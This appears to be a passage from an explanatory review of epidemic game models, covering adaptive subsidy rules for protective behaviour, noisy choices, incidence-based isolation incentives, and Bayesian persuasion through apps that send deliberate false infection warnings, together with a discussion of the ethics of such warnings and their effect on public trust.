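| 0.05 | 25% | 0.18 | 2.12% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.17 | 1.96% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 0.16 | 1.79% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.15 | 1.59% |

With a budget of 0.1, half the population adopts the safer strategy and prevalence falls from 2.26 to 1.96 per cent. This is a small return, because the planner pays for about 1,700 days of the safer strategy to prevent one infection. The method finds the best use of a given budget but does not test whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

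With more than two strategies, the best plan uses at most two of them, provided each further reduction in transmission costs more than the one before. Suppose people can also choose a strategy with a transmission rate of 0.17 and an extra cost of 0.06. With the same budget of 0.1, 29 per cent of people should use the safest strategy and 71 per cent the new one. This split lowers prevalence to 1.86 per cent. The planner then has to charge people a little for taking no precautions, or some would have no reason to take any.

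### The reward rule

A fixed payment can't hold the population at the 50 per cent target. If the planner pays slightly less than 0.2, nobody uses the safer strategy in the long run, and if it pays slightly more, everybody does and spending doubles. At exactly 0.2 people are indifferent, so any split can persist.

Martins and colleagues therefore let the payment for each strategy depend on a single number q that changes over time:

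ri = ci + qβi.

Strategies that the best plan leaves out get slightly less. A negative q reduces the payment for risky strategies more than the payment for safe ones. At q = −1, users of the safer strategy receive 0.05 and users of the riskier one pay 0.19. The difference is 0.24, so the safer strategy is better by 0.04 per day after its extra cost.

The rule for q compares the epidemic with a reference. Let ŷ and R̂ be the prevalence and immunity that would result if people kept behaving as they do today, and let B* be the target transmission rate. Then

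dq/dt = (ŷ − y) + η ln(y/ŷ) + (B/γ)(R − R̂)(1 − η − R) + υ²(B* − B).

- The two terms with y and ŷ are together negative when prevalence is below its reference. Prevalence then tends to rise, so the planner makes the safer strategy more attractive in advance. When prevalence is moderately above its reference, the planner can relax.
- The term with R is negative when fewer people are immune than in the reference state, which also means that infections are likely to grow.
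- The last term is negative when transmission is above the target. The planner chooses the weight υ.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is infected, nobody is immune, everyone uses the riskier strategy and υ is 0.806. The prevalence terms are then −0.24 per day, the immunity term −0.82 and the last term −0.01. The advantage of the safer strategy therefore grows by about 0.04 per day. The immunity term accounts for three quarters of the response in this example, although Martins and colleagues suggest that the planner can drop it at the start of an epidemic.

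### Why the rule works and limits the peak

Martins and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to prove that the population reaches the target. This quantity is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system changes. The quantity V used earlier to rule out cycles in the mask game was also a Lyapunov function.

Here the function has two parts. One part measures how much people could still gain by switching strategies. The other measures how far the epidemic and the transmission rate are from where they should be:

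W = B[y − ŷ + ŷ ln(ŷ/y)] + (B²/2γ)(R − R̂)² + (υ²/2)(B − B*)².

When people change strategies, B changes and W may rise. But the planner's adjustment of q is exactly the negative of the rate at which W changes with B. Because of this choice, any increase in W is offset in the part that measures people's possible gains. What remains is a steady loss:

−B²(y − ŷ)² − (ω/γ)B²(R − R̂)²,

plus a further loss as long as people are still switching. The total therefore falls until prevalence and immunity match their references. If transmission were still above the target at that point, the last term of the rule would keep lowering q until enough people switched to the safer strategy.

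The same argument gives an upper bound on peak prevalence. If the total never exceeds its starting value, neither does W, so the planner can calculate the highest prevalence possible with W at or below that value.

Martins and colleagues apply this to a planner who wants to halve costs. Everyone starts with the safer strategy, at a cost of 0.2 per person per day. In the long run, halving the cost raises prevalence from 1.59 to 1.96 per cent. But if half of the population switched to the riskier strategy overnight, prevalence would climb to about 3.05 per cent after twelve weeks, according to a step-by-step calculation from the SIRS equations. Prevalence overshoots its long-run level because only 32 per cent of people are immune at first, compared with 39 per cent in the new steady state.

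With υ at 0.806 or less, the rule guarantees that prevalence stays below 1.344 times its final level, or 2.64 per cent. A fixed payment gives no such guarantee because it does not slow switching when people switch too quickly. A smaller υ gives a lower limit but takes longer to bring spending down, so Martins and colleagues suggest the largest υ that meets the planner's limit. In their simulation with the Smith rule, prevalence peaked below the guaranteed limit.

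The guarantee is useful for moving between two endemic states but not for a new outbreak. In the earlier example with one infected person in 10,000, it ensures only that prevalence stays below about 44 per cent, whereas the peak would be roughly 14 per cent without any payments.

### Which revision rules the proof covers

The planner doesn't need to know exactly how people revise their choices, but the rule they follow must meet two conditions. The population must stop changing exactly when everyone is using a strategy with the highest payoff (Nash stationarity). People's response to changing rewards must also be passive, which roughly means it cannot add more to the Lyapunov function than the changes in rewards put in. A technical condition covers the case where rewards become very large.

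The Smith rule meets these conditions, as do other rules under which people compare strategies directly and switch at least as fast when the gain is larger. Rules under which people compare each strategy with the population's average payoff also meet them. Imitation and the logit rule do not, because both have steady states that are not Nash equilibria. Many epidemic games assume one of these two rules.

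### Diseases that kill

The original model ignores deaths from the disease. Certório, Martins and La (2022), in *Epidemic Population Games With Nonnegligible Disease Death Rate*, add a death rate δ. Deaths shrink the population, which changes the share of people in every group, so the equations become

dy/dt = [B(1 − y − R) + δy − σ]y

dR/dt = γy − ωR + δRy,

where σ now includes δ. The reward rule becomes more complicated, but the population still converges as long as δ is smaller than both γ and ω. The planner can only approximate the limit on the peak, by solving the problem separately for many values of B.

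In the paper's example, δ is 0.005 per day, immunity lasts about 91 days, and the planner again lets the transmission rate rise from 0.15 to 0.17. When υ is 2 or less, prevalence stays within about 1.3 times its final level. The paper reports that final level as 6.89 per cent, but its equations give 3.74 per cent, and the factor of 1.3 also fits the lower figure.

Even at 3.74 per cent, the disease would kill more than 6 per cent of the population every year. No government would accept this steady state to save money. The example shows that the mathematics can handle deaths, but a planner facing such a disease would need to include deaths in the objective.

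### Noisy choices

*Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to the logit rule and similar rules, under which people misjudge payoffs. The amount of noise in their judgments is μ, the reciprocal of the rationality parameter in the earlier logit rule. The paper also lets the extra cost of the safer strategy fall slightly as prevalence rises, which can represent fear of infection.

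Their example has the same two transmission rates and an extra cost of about 0.2. With μ at 1, the noise is five times as large as this cost, so money has little influence on people's choices. The rewards for the two positive budgets below come from their paper, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| Budget per person per day | Reward for the safer strategy | Share using it | Endemic prevalence |
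|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 1.99% |
| 0.15 | 0.287 | 52% | 1.95% |
| 1 | 1.325 | 75% | 1.78% |

Most of the reward money goes to people who would have chosen the safer strategy anyway, so a planner should find out how noisy people's choices are before committing a budget.

Park and colleagues propose to do this with surveys. The planner asks randomly chosen people which strategy they would use at a given reward level. If nearly all of them pick the one with the higher payoff, there is little noise, and if they split more evenly, there is more. In the simulation, the planner surveys 1,000 people every 30 days until it has 8,000 answers, which takes 240 days. This is longer than necessary, because their formula for the margin of error is very cautious. The usual formula would require at most about 1,540 answers, or two surveys. A more serious problem is that people may not do what they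 tell an interviewer they would do, as happened with nudges in the Swedish vaccination trial.

Until the planner knows μ, it has to assume the highest plausible value and aim for a less ambitious transmission rate to stay within its budget. Once it knows μ, it can change the target at once or gradually. Gradual adjustment produced a smaller second peak in the simulation, but the planner sometimes had to charge people instead of paying them. Adjusting q faster also lowered the peak but increased spending in the meantime.

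### Weaker conditions and capped payments

*Incentive Designs for Learning Agents to Stabilize Coupled Exogenous Systems* (Certório, Martins and colleagues, 2024) replaces the technical condition for large rewards with one that is easier to check. The new condition is that whenever people are still switching strategies, they move on average to ones with higher payoffs. The result still requires Nash stationarity and passivity, so it does not cover imitation or the logit rule. It does cover transmission rates that depend on people's choices in more complicated ways, such as when a mask's effect depends on how many others wear one.

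The new rule adjusts a separate reward for each strategy and continually pulls each one back towards its long-run value. This lets the planner calculate a limit on spending at every moment, while the 2023 rule controls only long-run spending. A finance ministry would probably insist on such a limit. *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (2026) adds a budget limit to the planner-led games described earlier.

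### New cases or current cases

A planner who ties an incentive to the state of the epidemic has to decide which number to use. *Incentives for self-isolation based on incidence rather than prevalence* (De Meijere and Martin, 2026) compares prevalence with incidence, the rate of new infections. In its SIS model, infected people decide whether to isolate. Staying at home becomes a greater burden the more they do it, while a sense of responsibility makes going out less attractive when there is more disease. The "incentives" in the title are the weights people give to the two numbers, and nobody receives any money. People learn by imitation, so the guarantees of Martins and colleagues do not apply.

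At the steady state, it makes no difference whether people respond to new infections or current infections. Prevalence is constant, so the number of new infections per infectious period equals the number of people currently infected. Early in an outbreak, new infections give a much stronger signal. If R0 is 3 and 1 per cent of people are infected, new infections are about 3 per cent of the population per infectious period. People who respond to new infections therefore start isolating sooner, and the peak is lower.

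In de Meijere and Martin's simulations, the difference was usually small, and average prevalence over the whole period hardly changed. The effect was largest when the disease spread quickly and people changed their minds quickly. Simulations on a contact network of Copenhagen students gave similar results.

The cost and length of isolation have a larger effect. When some people isolate and others don't, equilibrium prevalence is proportional to the total cost of isolating. In one setting, where R0 is 5 and isolation lasts until recovery, two thirds of people isolate and 60 per cent of the population is infected. Sick pay that covered half the cost would halve prevalence to 30 per cent. If the planner instead shortened isolation by 28 per cent, everyone would comply and prevalence would fall to about 43 per cent. These figures are calculated from the model's formulas.

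### What a planner could measure and pay

To use the 2023 rule, a planner must know prevalence, the share of people who are immune, how many people use each strategy, and how much each strategy reduces transmission. Some mistakes about costs correct themselves. Suppose the safer strategy costs 0.25 more per day in the two-strategy example, but the planner thinks it costs only 0.2 more. Too few people adopt it at first, so q falls until the difference in payments reaches 0.25 and half of the population uses the safer strategy. If the planner can pay people but not charge them, it spends 0.125 per person per day instead of the 0.1 it expected.

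The rule does not correct for errors in measuring prevalence. If tests miss some infections, measured prevalence appears below its reference. This would also happen if the epidemic were about to grow, so the planner pays too much for safety. With υ at 0.806 and everything else known exactly, missing 10 per cent of infections raises the share using the safer strategy from 50 to 62 per cent and spending from 0.1 to 0.124. If tests miss more than about 31 per cent, everyone adopts the safer strategy and the difference in payments grows without limit. A larger υ makes the rule less sensitive to such errors but weakens the guarantee on the peak. The 2024 rule should stop the payments from growing forever because it pulls them back towards their long-run values, but it would no longer fully correct for an error in the assumed cost.

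Official case counts can miss most infections, so they are unsuitable for this rule. Random testing avoids most of this bias but is imprecise when few people are infected. With 10,000 tests at a prevalence of 1.96 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.27 percentage points, almost as large as the entire effect of the budget. Random errors partly cancel out over many surveys, but the planner would have to respond slowly to benefit from this.

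Paying the right people is harder still. Martins and colleagues mention masks and vaccines as possible strategies. A clinic can record a vaccination, but the model assumes people can switch back, which they can't do once vaccinated. People who expected the payment to rise might also delay getting vaccinated. Masks fit the model better, but a planner can't check every day whether half of the population is wearing one. If the planner relied on people's own reports, almost everyone would have a reason to claim the reward.

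Isolation after a positive test is probably the most practical case because it involves fewer people, lasts only a few days, and an employer or health service can often confirm the test. A government could set sick pay at one of a few fixed levels, review the level each month using random testing, and cap the total cost. The proofs do not cover this scheme, so the government would have to test it in simulations with several revision rules and realistic errors in the data.

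## Using information to change protection

Subsidies and penalties change what protection costs. A planner can also change what people believe, which matters most when infected people have no symptoms and so don't know they are infected. Bayesian persuasion, a framework the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, describes how to influence people who know that someone is trying to influence them. A sender commits in advance to a rule for which message to send in each situation. People know the rule, so when they receive a message, they use the rule to work out how likely each situation is and then do what is best for themselves.

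Suppose that 10 of 100 people are infected without knowing it, and that each person will wear a mask if her chance of being infected is at least 50 per cent. Without any warnings, each person's chance is 10 per cent and nobody wears a mask. If an app warns only the 10 infected people, those 10 wear masks. If it also warns 10 healthy people, half of the warnings are false, and all 20 people warned wear masks. If it warns 11 healthy people along with the 10 infected, a warned person's chance of being infected falls below 50 per cent and nobody wears a mask.

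### What a warning means

Hota and colleagues apply this idea to the SIS game, in the paper that supplied the running example. An app warns every infected person and also a share f of healthy people, by mistake or by design. It tells everyone else that they are healthy. People know f and the prevalence y, but not whether they are infected themselves. (In the paper, µS stands for 1 − f, the share of healthy people who get a truthful message.)

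A share y of the population is infected and receives a warning, and a share f(1 − y) is healthy and receives one. The probability that a warned person is infected is therefore

π = y/(y + f(1 − y)).

If f is 0.2 and prevalence is 55 per cent, the app warns all 550 infected people in every 1,000 and 90 of the 450 healthy ones, so 550 of its 640 warnings (86 per cent) are correct. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, only 5 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

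Someone who gets the healthy message can be sure it is true, because the app never misses an infection. She decides as she would with full information. A warned person has to weigh two possibilities. If she is infected, a mask saves her CU − CP. If she is healthy, it gains her L(1 − α)by − CP, which may be negative. She wears a mask if

π(CU − CP) + (1 − π)(L(1 − α)by − CP) > 0.

At CP = 15 and a prevalence of 55 per cent, wearing a mask leaves an infected person better off by 7 and a healthy person worse off by 2.9. A warned person has an 86 per cent chance (π) of being infected, so she gains 5.6 on average from a mask and wears one. She would still wear one if that chance were as low as 29 per cent.

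### The five cases

Hota and colleagues distinguish five equilibria in their theorem. The table below gives the range of costs for each, calculated from their formulas, when the app tells 80 per cent of healthy people the truth (f = 0.2).

| Protection cost CP | Who uses protection | Prevalence with false warnings | Prevalence with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.44 | Everyone | 11.1% | 11.1% |
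| 2.44 to 12.1 | All warned people and some of the others | CP/22 | CP/22 |
| 12.1 to 20.6 | All warned people and nobody else | 55.1% | CP/22 up to a cost of 13.2, then 60% |
| 20.6 to 21.8 | Some warned people | Rises from 55.1% to 69.2% | 60% |
| 21.8 to 22 | Nobody | 69.2% | 60% |

When the cost of protection (CP) is low, everyone uses protection regardless of the app's warnings. At somewhat higher costs, when false warnings lead some healthy people to wear masks, other healthy people stop wearing them, so prevalence doesn't change. A subsidy for part of the population displaces other people's protection in the same way. At CP = 5, the app could falsely warn up to 88 per cent of healthy people without changing prevalence.

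False warnings lower prevalence when masks cost too much for people who know they are healthy to wear them. At CP = 15, only infected people wear masks under full disclosure, and prevalence is 0.6. With false warnings, a fifth of healthy people also wear masks, and prevalence is 0.55.

At CP = 21.85, everyone ignores the warnings and prevalence is 0.692. Hota and colleagues explain that warned people are no longer sure enough that they are infected. At this equilibrium 92 per cent of warnings are true, but a warned person would need to be 93 per cent sure to wear a mask, because a mask gives an infected person a net benefit of only 0.15 and a healthy person a net loss of 2.05. The infected people who would have worn masks under full disclosure therefore go without. By the model's equations, false warnings do more harm than good whenever CP is above about 21.1.

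This loss of credibility depends on the model's assumption that only infected people pay the penalty CU. If the authorities fined everyone who ignored a warning, all warned people would comply at any cost below 22. But the app's warnings would then impose a mask mandate on a random fifth of healthy people.

### How many false warnings to send

The following values, calculated for CP = 15, show how the outcome depends on the share of healthy people who receive a warning.

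| Healthy people warned | Warnings that are true | Warned people who ignore them | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 20% | 86% | 0% | 55.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 0% | 48.7% |
| 64.5% | 49% | 0% | 38.0% |
| 80% | 45% | 17% | 39.8% |
| 100% | 42% | 32% | 41.6% |

*Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* proves that whenever CP is above L(1 − α)(βU − γ), which is 19.8 here, the best fixed rule for lowering prevalence is to send as many false warnings as possible without anyone ignoring them. In its example with CP = 25 and CU = 32, the app should send false warnings to about 43 per cent of healthy people, which lowers prevalence from 60 to 47 per cent. When CP is lower, this rule is not always best. In another example, with a more infectious disease, every additional false warning reduced prevalence, even after some people had begun to ignore the warnings.

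An app that warns everyone gives no information, so the last row of the table also describes a population with no app, in which people know only the prevalence. In that population 41.6 per cent are infected, a lower share than when everyone knows their true status. At CP = 5 the difference is also large, with 12 per cent infected when people know only the prevalence and 22.7 per cent when they know their status. People who might be infected wear masks partly to avoid the penalty, and a truthful app removes this reason for healthy people.

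However, the comparison assumes that the authorities penalize infected people who could not have known they were infected. If they penalize only infected people whom the app has warned, a population without an app faces no penalties. Its prevalence is then 31 per cent at CP = 5 and 69 per cent at CP = 15, and a truthful app is better than none. A modeller should decide which infected people are penalized before comparing an app with no app.

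The sender can also vary the share of false warnings over time. In the simulations in *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics*, prevalence was always lower under such a rule than under the best fixed rule, though the gap shrank as both approached the same steady state.

### Wrong beliefs, noisy choices and missed infections

Hota and colleagues relaxed three of their assumptions in simulations with f = 0.2. In one test, people believed prevalence was 25 per cent higher or lower than it was. Overestimating it reduced infections and underestimating it increased them, but prevalence depended on the cost of protection in much the same way.

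Replacing accurate choices with the logit rule, which allows mistakes, lowered prevalence over a certain range of costs. Mistakes have the same effect when people know whether they are infected.

An app that misses some infections usually leads to higher prevalence than one that detects them all, because it tells some infected people that they are healthy and they take off their masks. By the model's equations, missing a tenth of infections at CP = 15 would raise prevalence from 55.1 to 56.4 per cent. Hota and colleagues found higher prevalence whenever the app caught more than about 70 per cent of infections but not all of them. When it caught almost none and CP was low, prevalence was lower than with perfect detection. This case is odd because, if the app warns a fifth of healthy people and hardly any infected ones, the people it warns are more likely to be healthy than the people it doesn't.

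Real apps would certainly miss infections. Some estimate the risk from a user's pulse, temperature, sleep and contacts, and others may depend on what users report. *Modeling Epidemiological Dynamics Under Adversarial Data and User Deception* (2026) studies people who misreport whether they wear masks or are vaccinated. Infections fell to nearly zero when there was little deception, and a well-designed policy could still control the epidemic when deception was widespread. These results concern false reports to the authorities, so they don't show that an app could send accurate warnings from such data.

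### Recommendations that change at every step

*Discrete-Time Sequential Persuasive Game for Containing SIS Epidemic Propagation* (*Decision Analysis*, 2026) studies a sequential version of the game. At each step, the sender recommends an action to each person instead of reporting that person's infection status. The sender chooses the recommendations that minimize prevalence at the next step, among those that people have an interest in following. Under certain assumptions, the paper gives formulas for the best recommendations when the sender knows exactly who is infected. As in the earlier game, telling people the truth is not always best.

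In the running example, this condition can leave little room for persuasion early in an outbreak. At CP = 15, a sender who recommends masks to all infected people can recommend them to only a limited share of healthy people, or nobody will comply. The limit is 0.5 per cent of healthy people when prevalence is 1 per cent, 6 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 36 per cent when it is 30 per cent. An app that always warned a fifth of healthy people would have no effect until more than a fifth of the population was infected.

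If the sender doesn't know exactly who is infected, there may be no recommendation that people are sure to follow, and prevalence and behaviour may not settle down. Suppose that prevalence is 1 per cent and the sender uses a test that finds every infection but also gives a positive result for 2 per cent of healthy people. Only a third of positive results would be correct. At CP = 15, a person wears a mask only if she is at least about 68 per cent sure that she is infected, so even an honest report of a positive result would not persuade her to wear one.

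### Public announcements about severity

A government can also send one message to everyone about how serious the epidemic is. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (Pathak and Kulkarni, 2022) models a population that does not know whether the infection level is high or low. Each person chooses how much effort to put into precautions, and benefits from her own effort and her neighbours' effort. The government commits to a rule for announcing "high" or "low".

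The best rule depends on how effort changes with people's belief that the level is high. Suppose both levels are equally likely, and people make an effort of 1 if they are sure the level is low and 3 if they are sure it is high. If the government always tells the truth, average effort is 2. Saying nothing is better if people who are unsure make an effort of 2.5, but worse if they make an effort of only 1.5.

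Exaggeration can work when people respond weakly to a small risk and strongly to a moderate one. Suppose the level is high with probability 20 per cent, and people make an effort of 3 if they think a high level is at least 50 per cent likely and 1 otherwise. If the government always tells the truth, average effort is 1.4. If it also announces "high" in a quarter of the cases when the level is low, half of its "high" announcements are true, so people still make an effort of 3 when they hear one, and average effort rises to 1.8. If people respond in the opposite way, the government should downplay the epidemic by sometimes announcing "low" when the level is high.

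Pathak and Kulkarni prove that, for a government that wants to maximize total effort, the pattern of contacts does not affect which messaging rule is best. Total effort equals the effort of a person without neighbours multiplied by a number that depends only on the network, and messages can change only that person's effort. This makes the result easy to apply to a large population. But the infection level in the model is fixed regardless of the precautions people take, so the result fits a single announcement better than a series of them during an epidemic.

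The best announcement also depends on the government's aims. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* (de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang, 2021) finds that a government has an incentive to exaggerate the epidemic if it values health far more than the economy, and to downplay it if it values the economy far more than health. If it weighs the two about equally, it should always tell the truth. A government exaggerates less and downplays more when the disease affects people's incomes more unequally.

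### The ethics of deliberate false warnings

A healthy person who receives a false warning at CP = 15 wears a mask that costs her 15 and is worth 12.1 to her. She would have been better off that day with accurate information. Knowingly sending her a false warning uses her to protect others.

The best defence of false warnings is that a person who receives one might have agreed to the rule beforehand. Everybody knows that some warnings are false, and the app picks the recipients at random. In the running example, a healthy person loses an average of 24.0 per day under full disclosure, but 22.6 with false warnings because there is less disease. Someone who didn't know whether she would be falsely warned would therefore prefer the rule with false warnings.

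This defence works only if the benefits of false warnings exceed their costs. The average cost for the whole population falls by 1 per cent, from 18.60 to 18.42. If protection costs more than about 19.6, false warnings raise the average cost even where they reduce prevalence. The model also leaves out the anxiety a warning causes. Nautilus reports that residents of Carnation, Washington, suffered lasting stress after eight false alarms from a dam warning system in four years. A phone warning is less frightening than a siren, but it would reach many more people.

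At CP = 15, an honest alternative to false warnings is a subsidy of 2.9 per user per day, which would also persuade a fifth of healthy people to wear masks and reduce prevalence to 55 per cent. The subsidy would cost taxpayers 1.85 per person per day. False warnings avoid this expense because healthy people unknowingly bear the cost instead.

### Trust after repeated warnings

In the model, people judge each warning as if it were their first. In practice they would remember earlier messages, which also contain information about whether they are infected. Suppose the app sends a new message every day and follows the rule that gives the lowest prevalence at CP = 15, warning 64.5 per cent of healthy people. Someone who got the healthy message yesterday and a warning today knows she can only have caught the disease since then. Her chance of being infected is about 27 per cent, well below the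 49 per cent at which she would wear a mask, so she ignores the warning. If the app warned 20 per cent of healthy people instead, her chance of being infected would be about 65 per cent, and she would still wear a mask.

False alarms can also make people trust a system less. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Participants were moderately less likely to follow the advice when there were nine more false alarms, which made 68 per cent of the recommendations to salt false.

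*Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* notes that people may stop trusting an app that tells the truth to only about half of healthy people, or fewer. It therefore adds a penalty for untruthful messages to the sender's objective. The resulting rule was more truthful, but prevalence was slightly higher. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* includes reputation in its model, where an agency has to choose between getting the right response today and protecting its credibility for later. *Optimal Credible Warnings*, by Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, models people who adjust their trust after false flood alerts and missed floods. It finds that an authority with low credibility issues warnings at lower probabilities of flooding, which could lead to more false alerts.

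False alarms may not damage trust if people know how often to expect them. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that when a missed disaster does far more harm than a false alarm, most honest warnings should turn out false. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet recommends scoring a forecaster's whole record instead of condemning each false alarm. Too few warnings are also a danger. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens.

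These arguments are much weaker for an app that warns people known to be healthy than for a sender who honestly reports a risk. People who forgive a mistaken forecast may not forgive a deliberate falsehood, even if the error rate is the same. None of the evidence comes from a health app that sends false warnings on purpose, so nobody knows how quickly its users would stop responding.

### Whether people know the rule

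Persuasion also requires that people know how often warnings are false and that the sender keeps to its rule. At CP = 15 there is a wide margin for error. If people thought the app warned 40 per cent of healthy people when it really warned 20 per cent, they would still believe a warning was 75 per cent likely to be true, and they need only 29 per cent to act on it. At CP = 20.5 they need 85 per cent, so the same misunderstanding would make them ignore the app.

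The sender could publish the false-alarm rate. *briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023), a guide for public warning agencies, recommends defining such rates and routinely telling the public how uncertain a warning is. But it reports that people differ widely in what they think a false alarm is, so publishing a number may not be enough.

People may also misinterpret a rule that they know. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), De Clippel and Zhang showed in 2022 that the usual method for finding the best rule still works if people's errors are systematic, though the sender would have to know those errors. The order and repetition of messages can also affect people who make such errors, whereas people who update their beliefs correctly respond only to the total information they receive.

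A government may find the rule harder to keep than to explain. At CP = 15, if people believed that the app warned only a fifth of healthy people, the government could secretly warn everybody and reduce prevalence from 55 to about 22 per cent before people had reason to ignore the warnings. Anyone who foresaw this temptation would trust the app less from the start. *Strategic Communications with Socializing Agents under Unknown Public Health Threats* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares governments that can and cannot commit to a policy of messages and penalties, and finds that those that cannot commit have fewer options and get worse results.

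An independent body could check the sender by testing a random sample of warned people. With f = 0.2 at CP = 15, about 860 of 1,000 people tested should be infected, and a much lower number would show that the app was sending more false warnings than disclosed. But if people can easily get the same test, those with false warnings will find out they are healthy and take off their masks.
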